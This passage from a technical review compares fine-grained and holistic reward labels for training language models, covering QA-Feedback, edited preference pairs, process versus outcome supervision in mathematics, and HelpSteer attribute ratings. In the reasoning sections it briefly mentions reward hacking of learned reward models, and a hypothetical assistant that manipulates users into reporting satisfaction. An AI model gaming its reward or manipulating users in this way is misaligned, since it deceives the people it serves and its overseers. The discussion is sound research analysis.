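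Wu and colleagues chose segment sizes on which people could agree. Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers and seldom highlighted exactly the same words. But they agreed for 83 per cent of sub-sentences on whether there was a relevance error, and for 92 per cent of sentences on whether there was a factual one. Each sub-sentence therefore got one verdict on relevance, each sentence one on factuality, and each answer one on completeness. Agreement on completeness was 85 per cent, but the workers marked three quarters of the answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 63 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues add that agreement on each type of error was higher than on overall comparisons, but give no figure for the comparisons.

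The same workers compared answers for the holistic version. Each task took about six minutes per question, including the time spent correcting each marked answer in the error-marking task, so both datasets cost about $1.65 per question. Excluding ties, the comparisons yielded 14,981 usable pairs, while the error marking yielded about 15,400 labelled sub-sentences and 5,000 labelled sentences.

The completeness reward model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, while the holistic model picked the preferred answer only 57.2 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the view that a focused judgment is less ambiguous than an overall one. That may well be right, but the two figures come from different tests. A program, rather than the workers, produced the comparisons that trained the completeness model. It matched each worker's corrected answer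 to sentences in the passages, did the same for four sampled answers, and ranked the samples by how much of the corrected answer's material they covered. This produced 6,821 pairs with mechanically consistent labels, which should be easier for a reward model to reproduce than 14,981 human opinions.

The models for the other two errors were only moderately accurate. The relevance model classified 69.6 per cent of sub-sentences correctly, and the 20 mistakes that Wu and colleagues read all concerned background information whose relevance was debatable. The factuality model classified 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly. Around 68 per cent of its training sentences had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" might have scored nearly as high. But the factuality model caught more than 80 per cent of the factual errors in direct answers to the question, where most factual errors occurred.

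### Better on each error, barely better overall

Wu and colleagues then trained T5 against each kind of reward and had workers judge the results on 200 test questions. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors, but fine-grained training reduced them more. Holistic training produced a model with more irrelevant and repetitive text than the starting model, while fine-grained training did not. For a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the starting model's answer put Arthur Meighen in office continuously from 1920 to 1926. Both trained models corrected the dates to his two short terms, but the holistic one also listed the years in which he led the Conservative Party.

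On completeness, the workers preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 19.5 per cent of cases (39) and the holistic model's in 9.5 per cent (19), and saw no difference in the rest. Chance alone would produce a margin this large less than 2 per cent of the time.

For overall quality, the workers rated the fine-grained model's answer better in 30.5 per cent of cases and worse in 24.5 per cent, with ties in 45 per cent. Wu's dissertation *Human-Centered Interactive Information Seeking* (2024), which also describes the experiment, reports that this difference is not statistically significant. If wins and losses were equally likely, a gap at least as wide as the observed 61 to 49 would occur nearly 30 per cent of the time.

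This is the pattern to expect from the arithmetic in the previous section. Labels on particular criteria helped most on those criteria and much less on overall preference, which also depends on other qualities of the answer. The fine-grained model still did well to be competitive on overall preference, since the holistic model had trained on exactly that kind of judgment.

The automatic scores need more caution, because they come from the reward models that the fine-grained version trained against:

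| | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Holistic training | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained training | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The two trained models scored almost the same on an outside measure, the overlap in wording with human-written answers (49.84 for holistic, 49.93 for fine-grained).

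The comparison also doesn't show why the fine-grained version did better where it did, because the two versions differed in several ways. The fine-grained version used three criteria instead of one, gave rewards during the answer instead of only at the end, and learned from marks and corrections instead of comparisons. Wu and colleagues don't report a run that applied the three error models only to finished answers, or one that gave each sentence a single overall score. Either would have separated the effect of the criteria from the effect of the timing. Their results do show that the combined changes were worth making for the same annotator time, at least for a designer who cares about these three errors.

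The paper also compares the effort of marking errors with that of writing answers. Writing an answer takes about 15 minutes, so writing answers to all 3,853 training questions would take about 960 hours. Writing 1,000 and marking errors in answers to the rest takes about 535 hours. The fine-grained model was more factual than a T5 trained on the full set of written answers, and its completeness was at least as good (22 per cent wins, 17 per cent losses). The saving in labour is large enough to matter even if the quality is only equal. Fine-grained training took about 1 per cent longer than holistic RLHF by the paper's estimate, and under 5 per cent longer by the dissertation's.

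### What the weights control

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the relevance weight by training three models that differed only in that weight, with the factuality weight fixed at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3. The paper doesn't label the unit for the lengths in the table, but it is probably tokens, which the paper uses for its output limit.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
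|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

When asked when the French joined the American Revolution, the model with the highest weight on relevance gives three sentences on French supplies and the treaty of 1778. The model with the middle weight adds a fourth sentence on Britain's declaration of war. The model with the lowest weight gives the same answer as the middle one but also names the two treaties through which France had recognised the United States. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers, and 24 fitted the general pattern.

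Changing the weight moves the behaviour in a predictable direction, but it is a poor way to change relevance alone. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 improved relevance by 12.4 percentage points and reduced factuality by 5.6. On the side-effect measure of Chang and colleagues, where 0 means no side effects, this change scores 0.41 before counting the large drop in completeness. A designer also cannot directly specify an answer length, such as 90 tokens. The first step down in the weight added 24 tokens and the second added 11, and each new value tried requires another training run of about 15 hours on two GPUs.

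The experiment also has no holistic run to compare on this point. Subtracting a length penalty from a holistic reward model's score would presumably shorten answers too. Separate error models let developers choose which kinds of fault to target, but nobody tested how much better that is than a cruder control.

Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn. The results come from the development set, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

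| Reward models used | Average length | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 |
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 |
| No relevance model | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 |
| No factuality model | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 |
| No completeness model | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 |

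Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its answer about the cost of raising the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* gives the same two-billion-dollar figure twice. Without the factuality model, the policy's answers were short and contained made-up claims. It said raising the ship cost two billion dollars, but the passage gives that sum for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

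Training without the factuality reward model lowered the policy's factuality from 73.5 per cent to 64.0 per cent. Training on some qualities can therefore reduce another that the designer leaves out. The rewards conflicted even when all three models were used. Factuality rose throughout training, but the relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered.

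### Edits in place of marks

Editing an answer, unlike marking its errors, doesn't require a list of error types. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the losing answer from each pair in an existing preference dataset and had it improved with as few changes as possible. For example, if an answer names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, the edit replaces iron with aluminium and adjusts the sentence that explains it. The edited answer then counts as the winner and the original as the loser.

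In form this is still a holistic label, one answer better than another. But the two answers are nearly identical, so the label points to the words that differ. The reward model scores every token, and the score of an answer with $T$ tokens is the average

$$R = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

These averages go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose two 20-token answers differ in one token. If the other 19 tokens get the same reward in both answers, they cancel, and the difference between the averages is the difference between the two differing tokens' rewards, divided by 20. Training then corrects only the rewards at that position. This cancellation is an idealisation, because a token's reward depends on the words before it and edits often change an answer's length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that the scheme allocates rewards well.

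What makes the paper useful is that it changes the data and the reward separately. The policy was LLaMA-7B, and the measure was how often Claude, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training data | Reward given to the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | Whole answer | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | Whole answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | Each token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

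The total gain was 5.1 points, of which 4.7 came with the edited pairs and 0.4 with the token rewards. The margin of error is more than four times that 0.4-point gain, so it is hard to accept the gain as a sign of the importance of token-level rewards, as the paper presents it.

The 4.7 points may also be partly due to something other than fine-grained labelling. The abstract refers to annotators, but in this experiment Claude 2 made the edits and Claude judged the results. The policy may have learned Claude's preferences, or facts that Claude's edits added to the original answers. The reward model's accuracy rose from 58.2 to 85.2 per cent with edited data, but if the test pairs also came from edits, they were already easier to tell apart.

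The speed result is more encouraging. Policy training with token rewards reached its best performance in two hours instead of four on the same eight GPUs, although training the reward model took about six minutes longer. Xu and colleagues give no time for the middle row of the table, so some of the speedup may come from the edited data. Still, the result agrees with the toxicity experiment, where the denser reward also made training faster.

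### Dividing one verdict among the sentences

Most of the later work on prose has gone after the denser reward without the extra labels. *S2T-RLHF*, from 2026, is a good example of what this can and can't do. It starts with the reward for the whole answer, $R$, and gives sentence $s$ a share $\omega_s$:

$$R_s = \omega_s R, \qquad \omega_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_s \omega_s = 1$$

A second step divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In the update, these shares only scale the credit each token receives. The credit's sign still depends on the whole answer.

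The answer about boiling water had a holistic reward of −0.35. If the method correctly assigns 70 per cent of the blame to the false sentence, that sentence gets −0.245 and the true one gets −0.105. If −0.35 is below average for that question, training makes both sentences less likely, but has a smaller effect on the true one. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, the true sentence received +1.1. A method that splits a single reward by non-negative percentages can shift blame towards the bad sentences, but it can't reward a good sentence in a bad answer. That requires information about the sentence itself, from a label or from comparison with many other answers.

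According to *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a study of reward models for machine translation, effective token-level reward models are harder to obtain and deploy than models that score the finished text.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* raises a more fundamental doubt about labeling segments. People can grade the steps of a mathematical argument, but the paper argues that a single segment of a summary or conversation often has no clear standard to meet, and that whole texts are easier to compare. QA-Feedback seems to be evidence against this, since its workers agreed more about sentences than about whole answers. But those workers had the source passages and a human-written reference answer, so they could look up whether a sentence was supported. Someone judging one sentence of advice about a difficult colleague has nothing comparable to check it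 against.

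## Grading each step or only the final answer in mathematics

Researchers can compare labels on parts of an answer with a label on the whole more cleanly in mathematics than in prose, because anyone with an answer key can check the result. The whole-answer label in this section therefore records whether a solution reached the right final answer, not which of two solutions someone preferred. Training on this label is called outcome supervision, and training on a verdict for each reasoning step is called process supervision.

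An outcome reward model is trained on labels for final answers and gives a whole solution one score, the estimated probability that it is correct. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps and scores every step. Multiplying the step scores is a common way to score the whole solution.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 50 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two, and the question is how many bags that makes. The correct working goes 72, 22, 11. A model might write this instead:

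| Step | Correct? | Plausible step score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 74 | No | 0.1 |
| 74 − 50 = 22 | No | 0.1 |
| 22 ÷ 2 = 11 | Yes | 0.9 |

The two errors cancel and the final answer is right, so the outcome label is "correct" and training pushes the outcome score towards 1, although the product of the step scores is 0.009. If the model had made only the first mistake, it would have ended with 12 bags, and outcome supervision would have labelled the solution "incorrect" and penalised it despite its having fewer mistakes.

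### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured two kinds of error in a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one mistake in the reasoning.

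The most outcome-based model was prompted with five worked examples to generate solutions, then trained on those that reached the right answer. The most process-based model trained on human-written solutions, which guide every step, though as demonstrations rather than labels. Each model then generated 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Trained on | Solution picked by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
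|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision was the more efficient way to get correct final answers. It needed one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution, and final-answer error was only slightly higher. Reasoning quality fell much more. In one solution, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks.

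The last two rows of the table give the closest comparison of the two kinds of label, because only the reward model differs. The gap is less than a point on either measure, and the trace error of 3.5 per cent would be 0.5 per cent if both raters had to object and 6.5 per cent if one objection were enough. The comparison is also imperfect because the process reward model was trained mostly on outcome labels, with a small supplement of step labels. Annotators had marked the first major mistake in only 1,560 solutions, so Uesato and colleagues started the process reward model from the finished outcome reward model, which had already trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems.

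The outcome reward model was fairly accurate on individual steps, even though it was trained only on outcome labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and the outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time, probably because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When the researchers trained the five-example model to raise this reward model's score, instead of training it directly on right answers, trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Much of the benefit of process supervision was therefore available without step labels. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

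### One judge, both kinds of label

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Annotators gave about 800,000 verdicts on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to improve the model that wrote them through reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows how well a reward model learns from each kind of label, but not what happens when a policy trains against that reward model.

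With reward models built on GPT-4, process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Choosing among 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. But the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process model's set was selected to include many convincing wrong solutions.

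To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model instead of annotators to label solutions for much smaller reward models. The small models all trained on the same sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem. One group received a label for each step up to the first that the large model marked wrong. A second group received one label per solution, "correct" if the large model marked no step wrong and "incorrect" otherwise. A third group received labels based only on a check of the final answer.

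The step labels and the large model's single label carry the same information when a solution is correct. When it is incorrect, both show that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where it is. The comparison therefore isolates the value of locating the first error.

Knowing that location improved results at every training set size. Single labels from the large model also worked better than checking only the final answer, which gives credit to solutions like the baker's. The paper shows these results only as curves, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8 per cent.

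A rough calculation, not taken from either paper, suggests why locating the first error helps. It assumes that solutions have ten steps and that the first error in an incorrect solution is equally likely to be at any step. If half the solutions are correct, the outcome label carries 1 bit of information and the location adds 1.7 bits on average. If 95 per cent are incorrect, the outcome label carries only 0.29 bits, because it is nearly always the same, while the location adds 3.2. The step labels then carry 12 times as much information as the outcome label. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument in words, though in their large-scale runs the process reward model did better on easy problems as well as hard ones.

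They also tested whether it matters which solutions get labels. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored another 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80 per cent were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those left. One label chosen this way was as useful for training as about 2.6 labels chosen at random, judging by the slopes of the fitted lines. A high-scoring wrong solution is informative because the reward model must have misjudged at least one of its steps.

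The factor of 2.6 covers only the labeling, not the work of generating and scoring all those candidates. The method also needs an answer key to identify wrong solutions. The experiments used only step labels, so it is unclear how much a similar selection would have improved results with outcome labels.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Lightman and colleagues report that a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Step labels performed better when there were many of them too.

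### Whether outcome labels are inherently weaker

Those experiments could reflect a real shortage of information in outcome labels or just poor use of it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. In their model, a solution has $H$ steps, each step has a hidden reward, and the outcome label is the sum. The learner looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the labels. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average total for a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average under the fitted rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

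$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled solutions, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The guarantee weakens only polynomially as solutions get longer, and keeping the same guarantee for twice as many steps requires eight times as many labels.

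The most important assumption concerns the coverage coefficient $C$, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. Suppose the data-producing policy chose evenly between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the same one. The ratio is 2 for any single step but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, for the whole solution. Earlier analyses depended on the whole-solution ratio, which grows exponentially with solution length, but Jia and colleagues prove that the single-step ratio is enough.

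The proof relies on many solutions reaching the same intermediate state by different routes and continuing from it in different ways, so that each beginning occurs with many endings. An error in the fitted rewards for the beginnings then can't always be offset by an opposite error in the rewards for the endings, so it shows up in the total rewards.

Text generated by a language model doesn't normally cross in this way. The state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the single-step ratio becomes as large as the whole-solution ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for methods that treat each token as an action. The limitation is serious because language models are the reason most people care about the question.

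Adding up step scores is also an odd way to model a mathematical argument, which is sound only if every step is. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study this all-or-nothing case and prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ labelled solutions, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with good single-step coverage. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, only one of them right. Random attempts succeed about once in a million, and a failure gives almost no information about which choice was wrong. With verdicts on all 20 steps, a single attempt would be enough to identify every right option. A model that already solves a fair share of its problems is in a much better position. When rewards add up, Ren and Xie find that having only the total adds a factor of $H$ that no algorithm can avoid.

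Jia and colleagues' theorem also covers only a fixed set of solutions collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for a learner that keeps producing new solutions, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome labels require exponentially more samples than step labels. Both guarantees concern average total reward. Fitted rewards can credit the wrong steps and still add up to the correct total, so neither guarantee implies a low trace error.

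### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

The best-known case for outcome supervision is a practical result from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a version named R1-Zero with rules that checked final answers, ran tests on code and rewarded the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1-Zero also solved 95.9 per cent of the 500 MATH problems on which Lightman and colleagues had reached 78.2 per cent by choosing among 1,860 attempts. The underlying models are too different for a fair comparison, but R1-Zero's results show that step labels were not necessary for high accuracy on these problems.

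DeepSeek tried process reward models and set them aside for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it uses more computing and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged, without giving figures, that they helped too little in large-scale training to justify the extra computing.

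The objection about reward hacking applies to learned reward models whether they grade steps or final answers. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason, and used a program that checks answers instead. That choice is good evidence for using such a program when one exists, but weak evidence about whether step labels or final-answer labels are better for training.

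Defining a step has probably become harder since 2023. R1-Zero learned to stop, reconsider and start again, so its reasoning can contain a wrong step followed by its correction. Lightman and colleagues' annotators stopped labeling at the first mistake, so their method would grade a solution that recovered from a mistake as failed.

### Step rewards inferred from outcomes

Since human step labels are expensive, many researchers now compute step rewards from final answers. Math-Shepherd, an influential early method, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and labels the step by how often the final answer is right. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight continuations per step. If six succeed, the step gets 0.75, and a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations to label. This approach replaces annotators' time with computing, but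 as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, the approach still requires known answers.

These labels measure whether a solution can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. After "6 × 12 = 74", a capable model may correct the error in most continuations, so the wrong step gets a high label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such self-corrections as a major source of noise and lowers the labels of steps that benefit from them.

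Results also depend on how a developer turns the estimates into rewards. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, a step that merely restates the problem receives 0.8, and a blunder that cuts the chance to 0.3 still receives 0.3. If the reward is the change in the chance, the restatement receives 0 and the blunder receives −0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, known as the advantage, leaves the best policy the same as under the true reward. Rewarding the chance itself can produce a policy that falls short by a third of the maximum reward.

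Another approach does without step labels. It trains a model on outcomes alone, then scores each step by how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. These scores locate errors poorly. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that one widely used version scores 23.8 to 25.4 out of 100 on average, depending on the scoring method. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that automatic step labels in general can be worse than both human labels and model judges' verdicts, but that keeping only the labels on which several methods agree improves reliability.

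*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed. It has a model examine a solution in writing and then predict whether the answer is right, and rewards only the prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes correct predictions more likely, so training should strengthen the checking too. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. The baker's solution violates that assumption, and a model trained this way would lose reward for rejecting it.

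Step scores seem to work best in training when they are secondary to the final outcome. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that raw step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. The method it proposes centres the scores separately for right and wrong solutions, so that they mainly distinguish between solutions with the same outcome. This improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, and the paper's ablations indicate that the gain came from the centring and a lower weight on erratic scores, not simply from adding step rewards.

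### When step labels are worth their cost

Step labels can help most with long solutions, provided that someone can divide the solutions into steps. Locating an error among 10 equally likely places takes 3.3 bits of information, and among 100 places 6.6 bits, while an outcome label carries at most 1 bit. But if a program can check answers for free, a developer can collect a huge number of outcome labels, and DeepSeek's results show how effective this can be.

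Step labels also help when a right answer isn't enough. A student who reads a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps learns bad arithmetic. Sound reasoning also helped a reward model recognise doubtful answers. When Uesato and colleagues let their models decline 30 per cent of questions, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on written solutions and threefold for the one trained on final answers. Rewarding only the answer gives designers little control over the rest of the text. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

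The case for grading each step is strongest where nobody can check the outcome directly. An annotator without an answer key has to look for a mistake to judge a solution, so marking where the first one occurs takes little extra work, as Lightman and colleagues note. Outcomes can also be misleading outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that achieves a good outcome by manipulating its users into reporting satisfaction. But step labels require people who can recognise a good step. In chip design, a program can measure the power consumption of a finished layout, but judging each decision along the way takes an expert.

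## Attribute ratings and preferences on the same answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, and many have no steps to grade. Rating the whole answer on several attributes is one way to get a finer label for these requests. A group at NVIDIA led by Zhilin Wang has been building datasets of such ratings, called HelpSteer, since 2023. In 2024 the group released attribute ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers, so researchers can compare the two kinds of label on identical text.

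### Five ratings for each answer

To build the original *HelpSteer* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity is the level of expertise an answer displays, and verbosity is its amount of detail, so a high rating on either can be good or bad. Helpfulness covers the answer as a whole, so it is a holistic label in the form of a rating. The other four attributes together explained 73 per cent of the variance in helpfulness.

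Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a smaller and cleaner set, with 10,681 prompts, two answers to each and at least three annotators per answer. They used it to train a regression reward model, which puts out one number per attribute and learns to match the ratings by minimising the squared error:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat r_k - r_k)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the annotators' average rating on attribute $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the model's prediction. If an answer's average helpfulness rating is 3 and the model predicts 2.5, that attribute adds 0.25 to the loss.

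Scores from a regression model have a fixed meaning, so a 4 is perfectly helpful whatever the prompt. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero and only rank answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore discard all training examples below some level of helpfulness with a regression model, but not with a Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues also argued that ratings teach a reward model more than two-way preferences do. A model that has to predict verbosity separately should be less likely to mistake length for quality. That is plausible, but they did not compare ratings with preferences on the same answers in that paper.

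Annotators agreed less on most of the finer attributes than on helpfulness. The table gives weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Attribute | First collection | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
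| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |

Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but the group also selected for agreement. It kept the three closest ratings out of up to five, and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. These filters removed about half of all annotations. Kappa for coherence is low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent (they averaged 3.64 out of 4), and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of the one in Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, where workers agreed more about specific errors than about overall quality.

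### Asking for an answer at a chosen level

NVIDIA built these datasets for SteerLM, a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. An attribute predictor learns from the human ratings and then labels a large collection of example conversations. The language model trains on those conversations with the labels included in its input, so it learns how an answer with verbosity 1 differs from one with verbosity 4. Users can then request the attribute values they want.

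Wang and colleagues demonstrated two of these controls on the 2023 model. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. At low complexity, the model described gravity as the force that pulls everything together, and at high complexity it mentioned the curvature of spacetime. The verbosity control clearly works, but the 0.6-grade rise in reading level is small. They measured each control only on its own attribute, so the results don't show how much the other attributes changed.

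An ablation suggests that the verbosity labels may well affect more than length. Training without HelpSteer's verbosity labels made answers shorter, but it also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.1 to 52.2 per cent, a bigger drop than removing the correctness labels caused. The same ablations make it hard to credit any one attribute with the model's quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, removing the correctness labels alone cut the score from 7.54 to 6.92, and removing all five attributes cut it to 6.90.

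SteerLM also beat a model trained with ordinary RLHF, which scored 7.21, but that model was trained on a different dataset. The closest control, trained on the same conversations without attribute labels, scored 6.29. This shows that the labels helped, but not that they helped more than preferences would have.

One weakness of SteerLM is that nothing in its training checks whether the answers have the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0, which the *HelpSteer2* paper introduced, uses the reward model for this. By Bayes' rule, the ideal distribution of answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ with requested ratings $a$ is

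$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model estimates a 0.6 probability that the first has the requested ratings and a 0.2 probability that the second does. The ideal model would then give the first answer 75 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and trained the model towards proportions calculated this way. Two rounds of this training raised its MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28, but did not help on two other benchmarks. The training always requested the same ratings (2 for complexity and verbosity, 4 for the other attributes), so the experiment tested answer quality but not whether the model could be steered by requesting different ratings.

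*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the HelpSteer2 ratings to test control directly. It defined profiles, such as high correctness with low verbosity, and tested whether a language model could pick which of two existing answers had human ratings closer to each profile. When a 70-billion-parameter model read the profile and chose an answer directly, it was right 57.2 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the model only scored each answer on each attribute and a distance formula made the choice, accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.0 and 59.0 per cent.

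Ordinary reward models were right about half the time across all profiles. They could hardly have done better, because a single fixed score ranks the answers the same way whatever the user wants. Separate attribute scores can also be reused for a new profile without calling the model again. This is good evidence that attribute scores allow more control than one overall score, at least for choosing between finished answers, which is easier than producing an answer that fits a profile.

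### One set of answers, two kinds of label

HelpSteer2's annotators compared the two answers to each prompt immediately after rating them. They said whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and used them for what they describe as the first head-to-head test of the two approaches on matched data.

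The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489, about the same as the first helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues again kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. Scores ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If a pair was scored −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, they would keep −1, 2 and 3, then discard the pair because those scores span 4 points. This filtering raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. These two higher figures measure agreement only among the judgments that remained after filtering, so a developer can't expect new annotators to reach them.

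The filtering seems to have helped. When the group put back the tenth of pairs with the widest disagreement, its best reward model lost a full point on RewardBench, the benchmark of answer comparisons that Liu and colleagues also used. Using every annotation instead of the closest three lowered the score by another 0.4.

To make use of preference strength, the group tried the margin loss that Meta had used for Llama 2 and a new one, which it calls scaled Bradley–Terry. With $\Delta r$ for the preferred answer's lead in score and $m$ for the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), the margin loss subtracts $m$ from the lead, while the scaled loss multiplies the whole regular loss by $m$:

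$$L_{\text{scaled}} = m\, L_{\text{regular}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta r)$$

The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

| Lead $\Delta r$ | Strength $m$ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

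The margin loss keeps widening the score gap between responses that the model already ranks correctly, until the gap exceeds the margin. The scaled loss corrects clear mistakes most strongly. The size of each correction depends on the slope of the loss. That slope never exceeds 1 under the margin loss, but it can reach 3 under the scaled loss when the model badly misjudges a "much better" pair.

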